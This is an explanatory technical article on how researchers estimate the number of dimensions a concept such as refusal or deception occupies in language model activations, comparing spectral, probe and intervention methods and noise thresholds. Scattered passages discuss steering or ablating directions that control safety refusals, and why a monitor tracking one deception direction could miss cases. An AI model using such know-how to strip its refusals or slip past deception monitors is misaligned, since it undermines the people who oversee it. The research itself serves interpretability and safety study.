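# Estimating the dimensionality of concept subspaces in language model activations

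## What a concept subspace is and what its dimension can mean

A concept subspace is the part of a language model's activation space, spanned by one or more directions, that researchers claim represents a concept such as refusal, truth or deception. Its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to span it. This determines how simple a tool for detecting or removing the concept can be. If deception lay along a single direction, a monitor could track that direction and an engineer could delete it. If deception took five directions, a monitor that tracked only one might miss most cases, and the behaviour might persist after that direction was deleted. Published estimates for the same concept disagree, partly because researchers use "dimension" to mean different things.

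### Activations and contrast pairs

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each token position, the model carries a vector, which is a list of numbers, from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) examined 17 models, whose activations each hold between 896 and 5,120 numbers. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with one axis per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

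Measuring a concept subspace requires choosing a layer and a token position. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes two common choices of position. One is the last token of the prompt, which captures the model's state just before it starts to answer. The other is an average over the tokens of the answer, which captures the concept as the model expresses it. The resulting subspace is specific to the chosen layer and position, and it may look different a few layers later.

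To find the directions that matter for a concept, researchers compare activations from contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs meant to differ only in that concept. For example, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, joined the same question to a correct answer in one input and an incorrect answer in the other. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference vector, in which whatever the two inputs share cancels out. But the inputs can also differ in unintended ways. To study refusals of dangerous requests, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. These prompts differ in topic and wording as well as in whether the model will refuse, so the difference vector reflects all of these differences.

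Stacking the difference vectors of all pairs as rows gives the contrast matrix. The average of its rows is the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. Most researchers who want a single concept direction use this average.

The difference vectors span a subspace, which contains every point reachable by adding multiples of them. Two vectors span a plane, for example, unless they lie along the same line, in which case they span only that line. The dimension of the subspace is the rank of the contrast matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. On real data the rank is useless by itself, because with 200 pairs in a space of 3,000 dimensions, a row is almost never an exact combination of the others and the rank will normally be 200. Every practical estimate therefore needs a rule for which directions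 count.

Projection splits an activation into a part inside a subspace and a part outside it. For an activation h and a direction v of length one, the part along v is (h·v)v, where h·v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Subtracting it leaves h − (h·v)v. With several perpendicular directions, one subtracts the part along each. Ablation subtracts these parts while the model runs. Steering instead adds αv to h, where α sets the strength.

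### The linear representation hypothesis

Work on concept subspaces builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. The hypothesis grew out of work on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, and in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten such pairs from a 300-dimensional embedding trained on news articles. They computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. One component explained most of the variance. When they ran the same calculation on ten random vectors, averaged over 1,000 draws, the share of variance explained fell gradually from one component to the next. This comparison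 is an early example of a null baseline, the result a procedure gives on data without the concept signal.

They took the top component as the gender direction, and added that the gender subspace could have more dimensions. Their ten differences were not parallel because different pairs carry different associations, words have second meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), and finite samples are noisy. These effects are still a problem for the field, because a second or third component might reflect any of them instead of more of the concept. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, credit the 2016 work with a broader claim, the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that some linear subspace contains all the information about a concept. That is a much stronger requirement than finding one direction that works.

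Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the hypothesis and identified at least three interpretations of it. The first is that the differences between all counterfactual pairs for a concept lie in a common one-dimensional subspace. The second is that a concept can be measured with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected. If angles are measured so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, the vector for measuring a concept is the same as the vector for changing it.

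That result has been proved only for the last layer, just before the model picks its next word, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In middle layers, where Cho and colleagues found correctness easiest to detect in most of their models, the three ideas are not guaranteed to correspond to the same vector or the same number of vectors. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, location, feature and dataset. They cite a set of word embeddings that scored 75% on analogy tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark of the same kind.

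A linear feature can have more than one dimension. Models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) counts a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds fail it because they never occur together. So finding that a concept "has two dimensions" can mean that it is one feature that needs a plane, or that one English word covers two separate features.

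### Three kinds of count

The methods for counting dimensions fall into three families, which roughly match the three ideas that Park and colleagues separated.

A spectral estimate uses only the contrast matrix and requires no classifier training or further model runs. The matrix's singular values measure how far the difference vectors collectively extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the estimate is the number of singular values that are clearly larger than the rest. It describes how the pairs differ, whether or not the model uses those differences.

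Probe estimates measure a concept's dimension by what a classifier can read from the activations. One version counts how many dimensions a classifier needs to do as well as it would on the full activation. Another counts how many dimensions one must remove before the classifier can do no better than guessing. The two counts can differ. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used two estimation methods to look for gender in BERT, an older text model. Each method found a single direction from which a probe could read gender as well as from the full representation. Because the information was redundant, they could still read gender after removing the direction found by an ordinary classifier, but they could hardly read it after removing the one found by an erasure method called LEACE.

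An intervention estimate counts how many dimensions one must change to induce or suppress a behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it as the dimension of the smallest subspace in which changes can reliably do both. Adding dimensions should improve control up to that size and hardly improve it beyond that. Because the estimate is based on the model's behaviour, it excludes information the model never uses.

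*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why the vectors from these methods are different objects, even though they have the same number of entries. If we stretch one axis of activation space tenfold, a steering vector along that axis must grow tenfold to have the same effect, but a probe's weight on it must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading. The singular values also change, so a direction that looked minor can come to dominate the spectrum. Exact rank does not change, but noise already makes it unreliable as a measure of dimension.

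Cho and colleagues show how much dimension estimates can vary for a single concept, the correctness of an answer. At the layer where their probes worked best, the activations as a whole had about 8 to 12 dimensions, a figure that isn't specific to correctness. A classifier for correctness did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. They also swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect answers to see whether the predicted correctness flipped, and this worked best with 1 to 5 dimensions on the five models they tried.

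### One direction that works, and all the directions involved

A sufficient direction is one that controls a behaviour by itself. Finding one does not show that it is the only one. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, the vector affects whatever produces refusals, but other vectors may also affect it in their own ways. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals, and that several distinct directions worked about equally well.

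Removal experiments can also mislead about dimension. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. With two classes, the averages can differ along only one direction, so removing a single well-chosen direction always reduces linear probes to a constant guess on the data used to choose it, however many dimensions the concept occupies. When Cho and colleagues erased one direction, the detection of correctness fell to chance, but they conclude that this result cannot distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

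A small invented model shows the difference exactly. Its activations have two coordinates, and a concept c is either +1 or −1. The activation is (c, 0) in context A and (0, c) in context B. The rest of the model acts on the sum of the two coordinates, which is c in both contexts. The contexts are equally common, and c is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in each.

One contrast pair from each context gives the difference vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). They are perpendicular and equally long, so the contrast matrix has two equal singular values and the spectral estimate is two. The estimate depends on the mix of pairs. With nine pairs from context A for every one from context B, the first component accounts for 90% of the total squared length, and a researcher who stops counting at 90% reports one dimension. Centring the difference vectors also changes the estimate. With one pair from each context,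 their mean is (1, 1), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These lie on a single line, so the estimate falls to one, and that line is perpendicular to the direction the model uses.

A probe along (1, 1) reads c perfectly in both contexts, so reading c requires one dimension. Any direction with two positive coordinates gives the correct sign of c, so the direction is not unique.

Steering is even more permissive. In context B with c = −1, the activation is (0, −1). Adding (2, 0) gives (2, −1), which raises the sum to +1 and flips the output, even though the first coordinate doesn't carry the concept in context B. The direction (1, 0) is therefore sufficient for steering, but ablating it removes the concept only in context A and leaves context B unchanged. The only single direction whose ablation suppresses the behaviour in both contexts is (1, 1). Ablating it turns (c, 0) into (c/2,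 −c/2) and (0, c) into (−c/2, c/2), both of which sum to zero.

In the pooled data, the point (½, −½) now arises equally often from c = +1 in context A and from c = −1 in context B, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover c without knowing the context. But a probe trained only on context A can still recover c from the first coordinate. Removing c completely from both contexts requires projecting out both dimensions.

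For the same four points, one dimension is enough to read the concept or control the output, but erasing the concept completely takes two. By the test of Engels and colleagues, the points contain no truly two-dimensional feature, only two one-dimensional features that never occur together. None of these answers is a measurement error, because the number of dimensions is defined only once someone states what the dimensions must do and on which data.

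Real image embeddings show something close to the invented case. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase one attribute from embeddings of face pictures, then tested for it within groups of pictures that shared a second attribute. Across 85 pairs of attributes, the erased attribute remained detectable within those groups in all four vision models they tested. They found the same in chest X-rays when they erased the presence of a chest tube. On the pooled images, an attacker with the erased embeddings did worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube could still be detected from the embeddings.

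## Principal components of contrast-pair differences

The standard spectral estimate applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the contrast matrix. PCA ranks directions by how much of the difference vectors each one accounts for, and the estimated dimension is the number of directions that account for a large amount. This number depends heavily on whether the researcher subtracts the mean difference before decomposing the matrix. Standard PCA software does this automatically, so the step is easy to overlook.

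### The procedure

Write sᵢ⁺ and sᵢ⁻ for the inputs with and without the concept in the i-th of n contrast pairs, and h for the activation at the chosen layer and token position. The difference vectors are:

Δᵢ = h(sᵢ⁺) − h(sᵢ⁻)

If an activation holds d numbers, the contrast matrix H has n rows and d columns. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors it into three matrices:

H = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, and so on, which are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and U gives each pair's relative position along each direction. The total squared length of the difference vectors is largest along v₁, then largest along v₂ among the directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The first k right singular vectors span a k-dimensional candidate for the concept subspace.

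The matrix M = HᵀH/n has eigenvalues λⱼ = σⱼ²/n, where σⱼ are the singular values of H. Each λⱼ is the average squared component of the difference vectors along vⱼ. The eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the difference vectors, so dividing λⱼ by this sum gives the share along vⱼ. Researchers choose k from these shares or from a drop in the eigenvalues, as the next section explains.

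PCA weights each difference vector by its squared length, so a vector ten times as long as the others counts a hundred times as much. A few unusual pairs can therefore produce a component of their own, and some researchers first scale every vector to length one. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of each direction, since v and −v fit equally well. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering library EasySteer, choose the sign by projecting both sets of activations onto the component and flipping it if the examples with the concept have the lower average.

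### Whether to subtract the mean difference

Standard PCA subtracts the average row from every row before decomposing the matrix, a step called centring. Plain SVD does not require centring, so Wang and colleagues treated the two as separate methods when they applied both to the same refusal data.

Write μ for the mean of the difference vectors, and C for their covariance matrix, which describes how they scatter around μ. Then

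M = C + μμᵀ

An uncentred decomposition of M includes both the mean of the pair differences and the scatter around it, while a centred decomposition uses C and includes only the scatter.

This matters a lot for the difference vectors (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). Each pair moves the activation by 3 along the first axis and by 1 in another direction, which varies between pairs. The mean difference is (3, 0, 0).

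Without centring, the eigenvalues are 9, 0.5 and 0.5. The first component points along the mean difference and accounts for 90% of the total, so most researchers would report one dimension. With centring, the vectors become (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, which suggests two dimensions. Both of their components are orthogonal to the mean difference, so the two-dimensional "concept subspace" excludes the only direction the four pairs share.

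When the mean lies exactly along the first uncentred component, as it does here, centring lowers that component's eigenvalue by the squared length of μ and leaves the other components unchanged. If the pair differences do not vary along μ, the eigenvalue falls to zero and every later component moves up a place. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes this pattern. The same data can therefore have two components with centring and three without it.

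If every contrast pair shifts the activation by exactly the same vector, the concept is one-dimensional and uncentred SVD finds its direction. But Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the first centred component is undefined in this case, because the differences don't vary.

Centring does not always remove the mean direction, though. If the four vectors are instead (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1), the mean is still (3, 0, 0), but two pairs now express the concept weakly and two express it strongly. The centred eigenvalues are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first component again lies along the mean difference. This component appears because the pairs differ in strength, and its eigenvalue depends on how much their strength varies.

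Something like this seems to happen in real models. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) formed each pair from a single request, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. They centred the differences so that the components would reflect covariance rather than an offset in the mean. They looked for components along which a pair's position correlated with how strongly the model preferred the word "REFUSE" to "COMPLY". Two such components accounted for most of the variance that correlated with this preference. So the components of centred differences can still capture the decision to refuse when its strength varies across requests.

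Centred components are harder to interpret when the pairs are not closely matched. If a researcher pairs harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones, C is roughly the covariance of the harmful activations plus that of the harmless ones. Its leading components then describe how prompts vary within each group, which may be mostly by topic.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes a case where PCA on contrast-pair differences fails completely. The package repeng extracts steering vectors and offers this method as an option. The blogger kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and varied the word in the negative one. Because the positive activation was the same in every pair, subtracting the mean difference cancelled it exactly and left only the variation among the negative prompts. The resulting direction matched the first principal component of the negative activations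 alone, with a cosine of 1.000 at every layer. Directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, against about 0.98 for the difference in means. The blogger limits the complaint to fixed positive prompts, and repeng's usual pairs vary on both sides.

### Evidence on which version works better

Centred PCA and uncentred SVD often give different results when researchers use the directions to steer models. Wang and colleagues built subspaces from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-3B, directions from centred PCA, uncentred SVD and a clustering method all controlled safety refusals reliably. On Llama-3.1-8B, uncentred SVD and clustering worked, but centred PCA did not. One possible explanation is that the shift shared across pairs produces most of the steering effect in Llama, while in Qwen some of the relevant signal also varies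 between pairs. Two models are too few to establish this.

Im and Li argue for keeping the mean on theoretical grounds. They prove that of all the fixed vectors one could add to the negative activations, the mean difference brings them closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. This follows from a basic property of averages, and it doesn't guarantee the largest change in behaviour. But in their experiments, steering Llama-7B-Chat with the mean difference beat steering with the first principal component on multiple-choice questions about each of seven behaviours. The mean difference reached 90% accuracy for both refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), while the component reached 64% and 68% respectively.

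These results may be evidence against centring more than against PCA. Im and Li were testing a method from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which popularised PCA on differences as a way to read and control concepts in language models. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues multiplied every other difference vector by −1 before running PCA. The flipped and unflipped vectors largely cancel in the average, so centring removes little. Flipping the first and third vectors in the original four-vector example gives centred eigenvalues of 9, 0.5 and 0, and the first component is again the shared shift. Im and Li's formula has no alternating signs, so as written it describes a version that loses the shared shift.

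A third version under the same name supports this reading. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean of the reference examples from each positive activation, then took the top singular vector without further centring. On Gemma-2-9B, this nearly matched the mean difference at steering emotions, scoring 78.4 against 78.9. The comparison with Im and Li's results is loose because the models and tasks differ, but "PCA on the differences" is clearly not a complete description of a method.

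There is also evidence that the scatter around the mean difference contains useful information, not just noise. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took the centred components of differences between activations for good and bad completions, just before the layer that turns activations into word scores. It then weakened, removed or reversed the part of each new activation that lay in this subspace. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of unnecessary tool calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, while adding the mean difference left it at 97.7%. The two interventions also differ in their location and in how they change the activation, so the gap can't all be attributed to centring.

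Researchers estimating dimensionality could report both the centred and uncentred spectra, along with the angle between μ and each centred component. If the first uncentred component is nearly parallel to μ and the centred eigenvalues are small, one shared direction describes the pairs well. Large centred eigenvalues show that the differences vary across pairs, but further tests are needed to determine whether that variation is related to the concept.

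### Variants of the decomposition

EasySteer offers two similar kinds of PCA that can give different results. The first, which Xu and colleagues call "Diff PCA", runs PCA on the difference vectors, so with ordinary centring it removes the mean difference. The second, "Center PCA", subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, leaving Δᵢ/2 for the positive member and −Δᵢ/2 for the negative one. These vectors average to exactly zero, so centring them changes nothing and Center PCA keeps the mean difference. Its components are the same as those of uncentred SVD on the differences, and every eigenvalue is a quarter as large.

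*SLAM* (2026), a method for watermarking generated text, applies uncentred SVD to pairwise differences in sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active. *SLAM* then flips each component to agree in sign with the mean difference. In models with about 2 billion parameters, a few features that fire together represent many of the structural concepts it uses, and one feature is enough for the watermark. In 9-billion-parameter models, the same concept is spread over 5 to 15 features that each discriminate weakly. These counts depend on the autoencoder as well as the model, so they are not directly comparable with counts in the residual stream.

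Another option is to average the activations of each class, then decompose only the class means. Averaging reduces the effect of features peculiar to individual inputs but discards all information about how pairs vary. Because two class means differ along only one direction, this method always returns one dimension for a two-class concept, whatever the model.

K-means clustering sorts the difference vectors into k groups and uses the average of each group as a direction. With k = 1, the direction is the mean difference. With k = 2, one solution for the original four vectors has the averages (3, ½, ½) and (3, −½, −½), which are about 27 degrees apart. Cluster averages are generally not perpendicular, and those for k = 3 may not include those for k = 2. The method produces no eigenvalues, so a researcher has to choose k another way, such as by testing how well each set of directions steers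 the model.

The table applies these methods to the original four difference vectors.

| Method | Leading direction | Share of total | Directions with a non-zero share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred SVD of differences | mean difference | 90% | 3 |
| Centred PCA of differences | any direction perpendicular to the mean difference | 50% | 2 |
| Alternating signs, then centred PCA | mean difference | 95% | 2 |
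| PCA after centring each pair | mean difference | 90% | 3 |
| PCA of the two class means | mean difference | 100% | 1 |

### Subtracting nuisance variation

None of these methods separates variation in the concept from variation in anything else that differs between the members of a pair. If topic varies more than the concept does, the leading components capture topic. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) addresses this with a background dataset that contains the unwanted variation but not the signal of interest. It computes covariance matrices A for the target data and B for the background data, then takes the leading eigenvectors of A − αB. A larger α penalises background variation more heavily.

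Xenos and colleagues adapted the idea to steering with several concepts at once. They centre all activations on the average of the class means. For each class c, they compute a scatter matrix S_c, which adds the covariance within the class to the outer product of its mean with itself, just as M adds μμᵀ to C. For a target class t, they decompose

A_t = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

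and keep the k leading eigenvectors. With r = 0 this is ordinary uncentred PCA on the target class. As r grows, the method gives up directions along which the other classes also vary or sit far from the common centre.

Suppose the target class has a scatter of 4 along a topic axis and 2 along a concept axis, while the other classes average 5 and 0.5. PCA on the target class ranks the topic axis first. If we subtract r times the other classes' average scatter, r = 1 gives eigenvalues of −1 for topic and 1.5 for the concept, so only the concept axis has more scatter in the target class than elsewhere. But r = 0.5 gives 1.5 and 1.75, and both axes look relevant. Anyone reporting a dimension count from this method therefore has to state r.

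To test whether the subtraction works, Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a nuisance factor, topic imbalance, into their data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its data from a single topic.

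The skewed data cut the score from 0.565 to 0.306 for a method that steers with the target's average displacement from the common centre. Its steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so it was mostly steering towards the topic. Projecting the displacement onto the contrastive subspace lowered the cosine to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, 88% of the contrastive method's score on balanced data. The contrastive method used no topic labels, yet its score was close to the 0.583 obtained by using the true labels to delete the planted direction.

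This is good evidence that one can remove a known kind of contamination, but it doesn't give the concepts' dimension. Xenos and colleagues use the subspace as a filter and end up with one steering vector. A filter with 32 dimensions did almost as well as one tuned for each concept, but that is little evidence of how many of the 32 carry the concept. The subtraction also depends on the comparison classes. If a nuisance appears only in the target class, the method can't distinguish it from the concept. If the other classes share part of the concept, the method subtracts that part too.

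*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) tested a related method on single attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The heads were 8 or 16 dimensions wide and were trained on a task with two hidden variables, each with a known dimension between 2 and 12. The method recovered the correct dimension of both variables whenever the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Otherwise the head represented the variables in overlapping directions, known as superposition, and the count was no longer reliable. If the residual stream of a large model also stores many overlapping concepts, as many researchers believe, the conditions for a reliable count may be rare there.

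### Limits set by the number of pairs or classes

The number of contrast pairs limits how many dimensions these methods can find, regardless of how many the model uses to represent the concept. A contrast matrix with n rows has rank at most n, or n − 1 after centring, and its rank can't exceed the width of the activation. Zou and colleagues found that between 5 and 128 stimuli were typically enough to find a useful direction. That may be enough for one direction, but five pairs can reveal at most five dimensions, or four after centring.

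The centred means of m classes span at most m − 1 dimensions, because they add up to zero and any one of them is determined by the rest. Software may not enforce this limit. One step in *ParaGeo* (2026), a study of vocal qualities in speech models, extracts eight directions from the centred means of eight sentences. Only seven can have any variance, but the code also keeps the eighth, which is arbitrary.

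*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent the language of a prompt, provides the clearest demonstration of such a ceiling. The study gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same maths problems in eleven languages and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. It then estimated the dimensionality in two ways. The first was to decompose the eleven language means, which could give at most ten dimensions. The second was to subtract each problem's average over its eleven translations, scale each difference to length one, and run centred PCA on the differences from all problems. With 7,500 problems, the second method could give many more than ten dimensions.

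To compare them, Punglia and colleagues took the difference between the activations for two translations of a problem, measured what fraction of its squared length fell inside each subspace, and averaged this over all 55 pairs of languages. On held-out problems at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, the ten dimensions from the language means captured 43.1%. Ten dimensions from the within-problem differences captured 47.9%, 20 captured 56.5%, and 100 captured 74.0%. A random 100-dimensional subspace captured 2.8%. A researcher who used only the language means could have reported that language has ten dimensions, when ten was just the number of languages minus one.

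Translating a problem also changes its wording and how it splits into tokens, and some of the captured variation may come from that, so these results don't show that language takes a hundred dimensions either. Punglia and colleagues also ran ordinary PCA on all the activations, without language labels. On a second set of problems, at the layers where the language means captured least, ten of these generic directions captured 26.5% of the variation in one model, compared with 24.0% for the language means. So a good part of what these subspaces capture is variation that is large in the model anyway.

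After Punglia and colleagues projected out subspaces of up to 100 dimensions, classifiers retrained on the remaining activations still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained before the projection often failed. In three of the four models, their accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% after the ten dimensions from the language means were removed. The projection disrupted the signal these classifiers used but left many others that new ones could use to identify the language.

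When Punglia and colleagues edited these subspaces while Qwen2.5 solved problems, larger subspaces did not give better control. Without any edit, 62.6% of answers were both correct and in the language of the question. A ten-dimensional edit raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the model switched languages so often that only 53.8% of answers met both criteria. With a one-dimensional edit, 64.2% met both. This improvement over no edit is small, and they chose the edit on the same benchmark they used to score it, so the result needs confirmation on new problems.

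## Deciding how many components are more than noise

Noise gives a contrast matrix about as many nonzero eigenvalues as it has pairs, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding how many components to attribute to the concept. Some rules ignore noise, while others compare the spectrum with what noise would produce and fail if the comparison data are badly made.

### Variance thresholds and soft counts

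The simplest rule keeps the smallest k for which the first k eigenvalues make up a chosen share τ of the total:

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) ≥ τ

Common choices for τ are 90% and 95%. The four-vector example has uncentred eigenvalues of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, so the 90% rule gives one dimension, the 95% rule gives two, and any higher threshold gives three. Nothing in the data favours one of these thresholds over the others.

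A strict threshold can give a large count. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) applied a 98% threshold to the subspace a language model uses for a task demonstrated in its prompt, and found a rank of about 60 to 74. The rank hardly changed with the number of examples used for the estimate, or with the number of demonstrations in the prompt, which ranged from 2 to 12. This is some evidence against pure noise, because the rank of pure noise would keep growing with the sample. But the stability doesn't justify choosing 98%, since a lower threshold would give a smaller rank that might be just as stable.

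The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

PR = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. For the four vectors, the ratio is 10²/(81 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.23 without centring and 1²/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2 after centring. A tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the ratio.

The participation ratio is insensitive to smaller components when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. If the first component has a share p₁ of the total, the ratio can't exceed 1/p₁². With a share of 90%, the ceiling is about 1.23, whether the other 10% lies along two directions or a hundred. A low uncentred ratio may therefore mean only that the mean difference is large.

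Entropy-based effective rank gives more weight to small components. With pⱼ as the share of the j-th eigenvalue, it is

exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

The effective rank of the four vectors is 1.48 without centring. If the last 10% of the eigenvalue total were spread evenly over a hundred directions, the effective rank would rise to 2.19, while the participation ratio would stay at 1.23. Noise can therefore inflate the effective rank more easily. Some researchers compute the shares from singular values instead of eigenvalues, which gives 2.34 for these vectors, so a reported effective rank is hard to interpret without its formula.

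The term "participation ratio" also refers to more than one quantity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) applied it to a subspace spanned by difference vectors between translations, and found that the effective dimension of language grew with the number of languages, up to half of the available dimensions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to the coordinates of each concept vector, and found median values in the hundreds across 1,036 concepts. These values measure how many coordinates one direction spreads over, so a concept that occupies exactly one dimension can have a value of 500.

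### What noise alone produces

Suppose that 200 difference vectors, each with 4,096 entries, contain only independent noise of variance one. The true covariance matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues, all equal to one, because the variance is the same in every direction. The sample covariance matrix has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to about 4,096 and so average about 20.5.

They are not all equal, either. The Marčenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the range over which the eigenvalues of pure noise spread. With d coordinates and n pairs, the upper edge is

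(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + √(4096/200))² ≈ 30.5

and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 12.4. So the top component appears to have 30 times the variance that any direction really has. The rules above give the following counts for this noise and for the four vectors.

| Rule | Four vectors, uncentred | Four vectors, centred | Pure noise, 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of variance | 1 | 2 | about 171 |
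| 95% of variance | 2 | 2 | about 185 |
| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 2 | about 191 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.48 | 2 | about 195 |

The noise counts mostly reflect the number of pairs. With 400 pairs, the 90% rule would give about 330.

Noise also hides real components. Suppose one direction has a true variance λ, including the noise along it, while every other direction has variance one. Writing γ for d/n, the standard result, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out, is that the direction produces a separate eigenvalue only if

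λ > 1 + √γ

With 200 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 5.5 times the noise variance. Above that level, the top sample eigenvalue approaches λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1)), and the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions approaches

(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1))

| True variance along the direction | Top sample eigenvalue | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.5 | 0 |
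| 6 | 30.6 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 32.8 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 70.9 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 220.6 | 0.95 |

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue is the same as noise alone would produce, and *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that its eigenvector tends to be perpendicular to the true direction. Both results are limits for large matrices. At any fixed size the change is gradual, and *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) describes a rising probability of losing the true direction rather than a sharp cutoff.

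Detecting a component is much easier than estimating its direction. A component with ten times the noise variance has an eigenvalue above the noise edge, but its estimated direction is about 61 degrees from the real one, so steering or ablating along that estimate mostly acts on noise. Adding pairs helps slowly, because the variance above the noise level needed for detection falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the detection threshold is still 2.4 times the noise variance.

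The mean difference μ is easier to detect. In an uncentred decomposition, its squared length acts like extra variance along μ, so it becomes detectable once its squared length exceeds about 4.5, or its length about 2.1. A typical noise vector in this example has length 64, so a mean difference far too small to notice in any one pair can still produce a clear first component.

### Correcting the participation ratio for sample size

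Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out how far a small sample distorts the participation ratio. If P is the number of inputs and Q the number of recorded neurons, then approximately

1/PR(naive) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The 1/Q term accounts for electrodes recording only some of the neurons in a brain region. A language model's activation is available in full, so only the inputs are a sample and the term drops out. In the noise example this leaves 1/200 + 1/4096, whose reciprocal is the naive estimate of 191, although the true value is 4,096. The bias is serious for high-dimensional spectra but almost negligible for very low-dimensional ones. With 200 pairs, true values of 500, 50 and 5 would give naive estimates of about 143, 40 and 4.9.

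The bias arises because the estimate from a finite sample includes comparisons of each vector with itself. Without centring, the denominator of the ratio is the average of (Δᵢ·Δⱼ)² over all i and j. This squared product averages 4,096 for two different noise vectors and about 16.8 million for a vector paired with itself. Only one product in 200 pairs a vector with itself, but these products raise the average to about 88,000. The corrected estimator averages only over distinct inputs, and can do the same for neurons. Centring introduces products of up to four inputs, and the estimator requires all four to be different.

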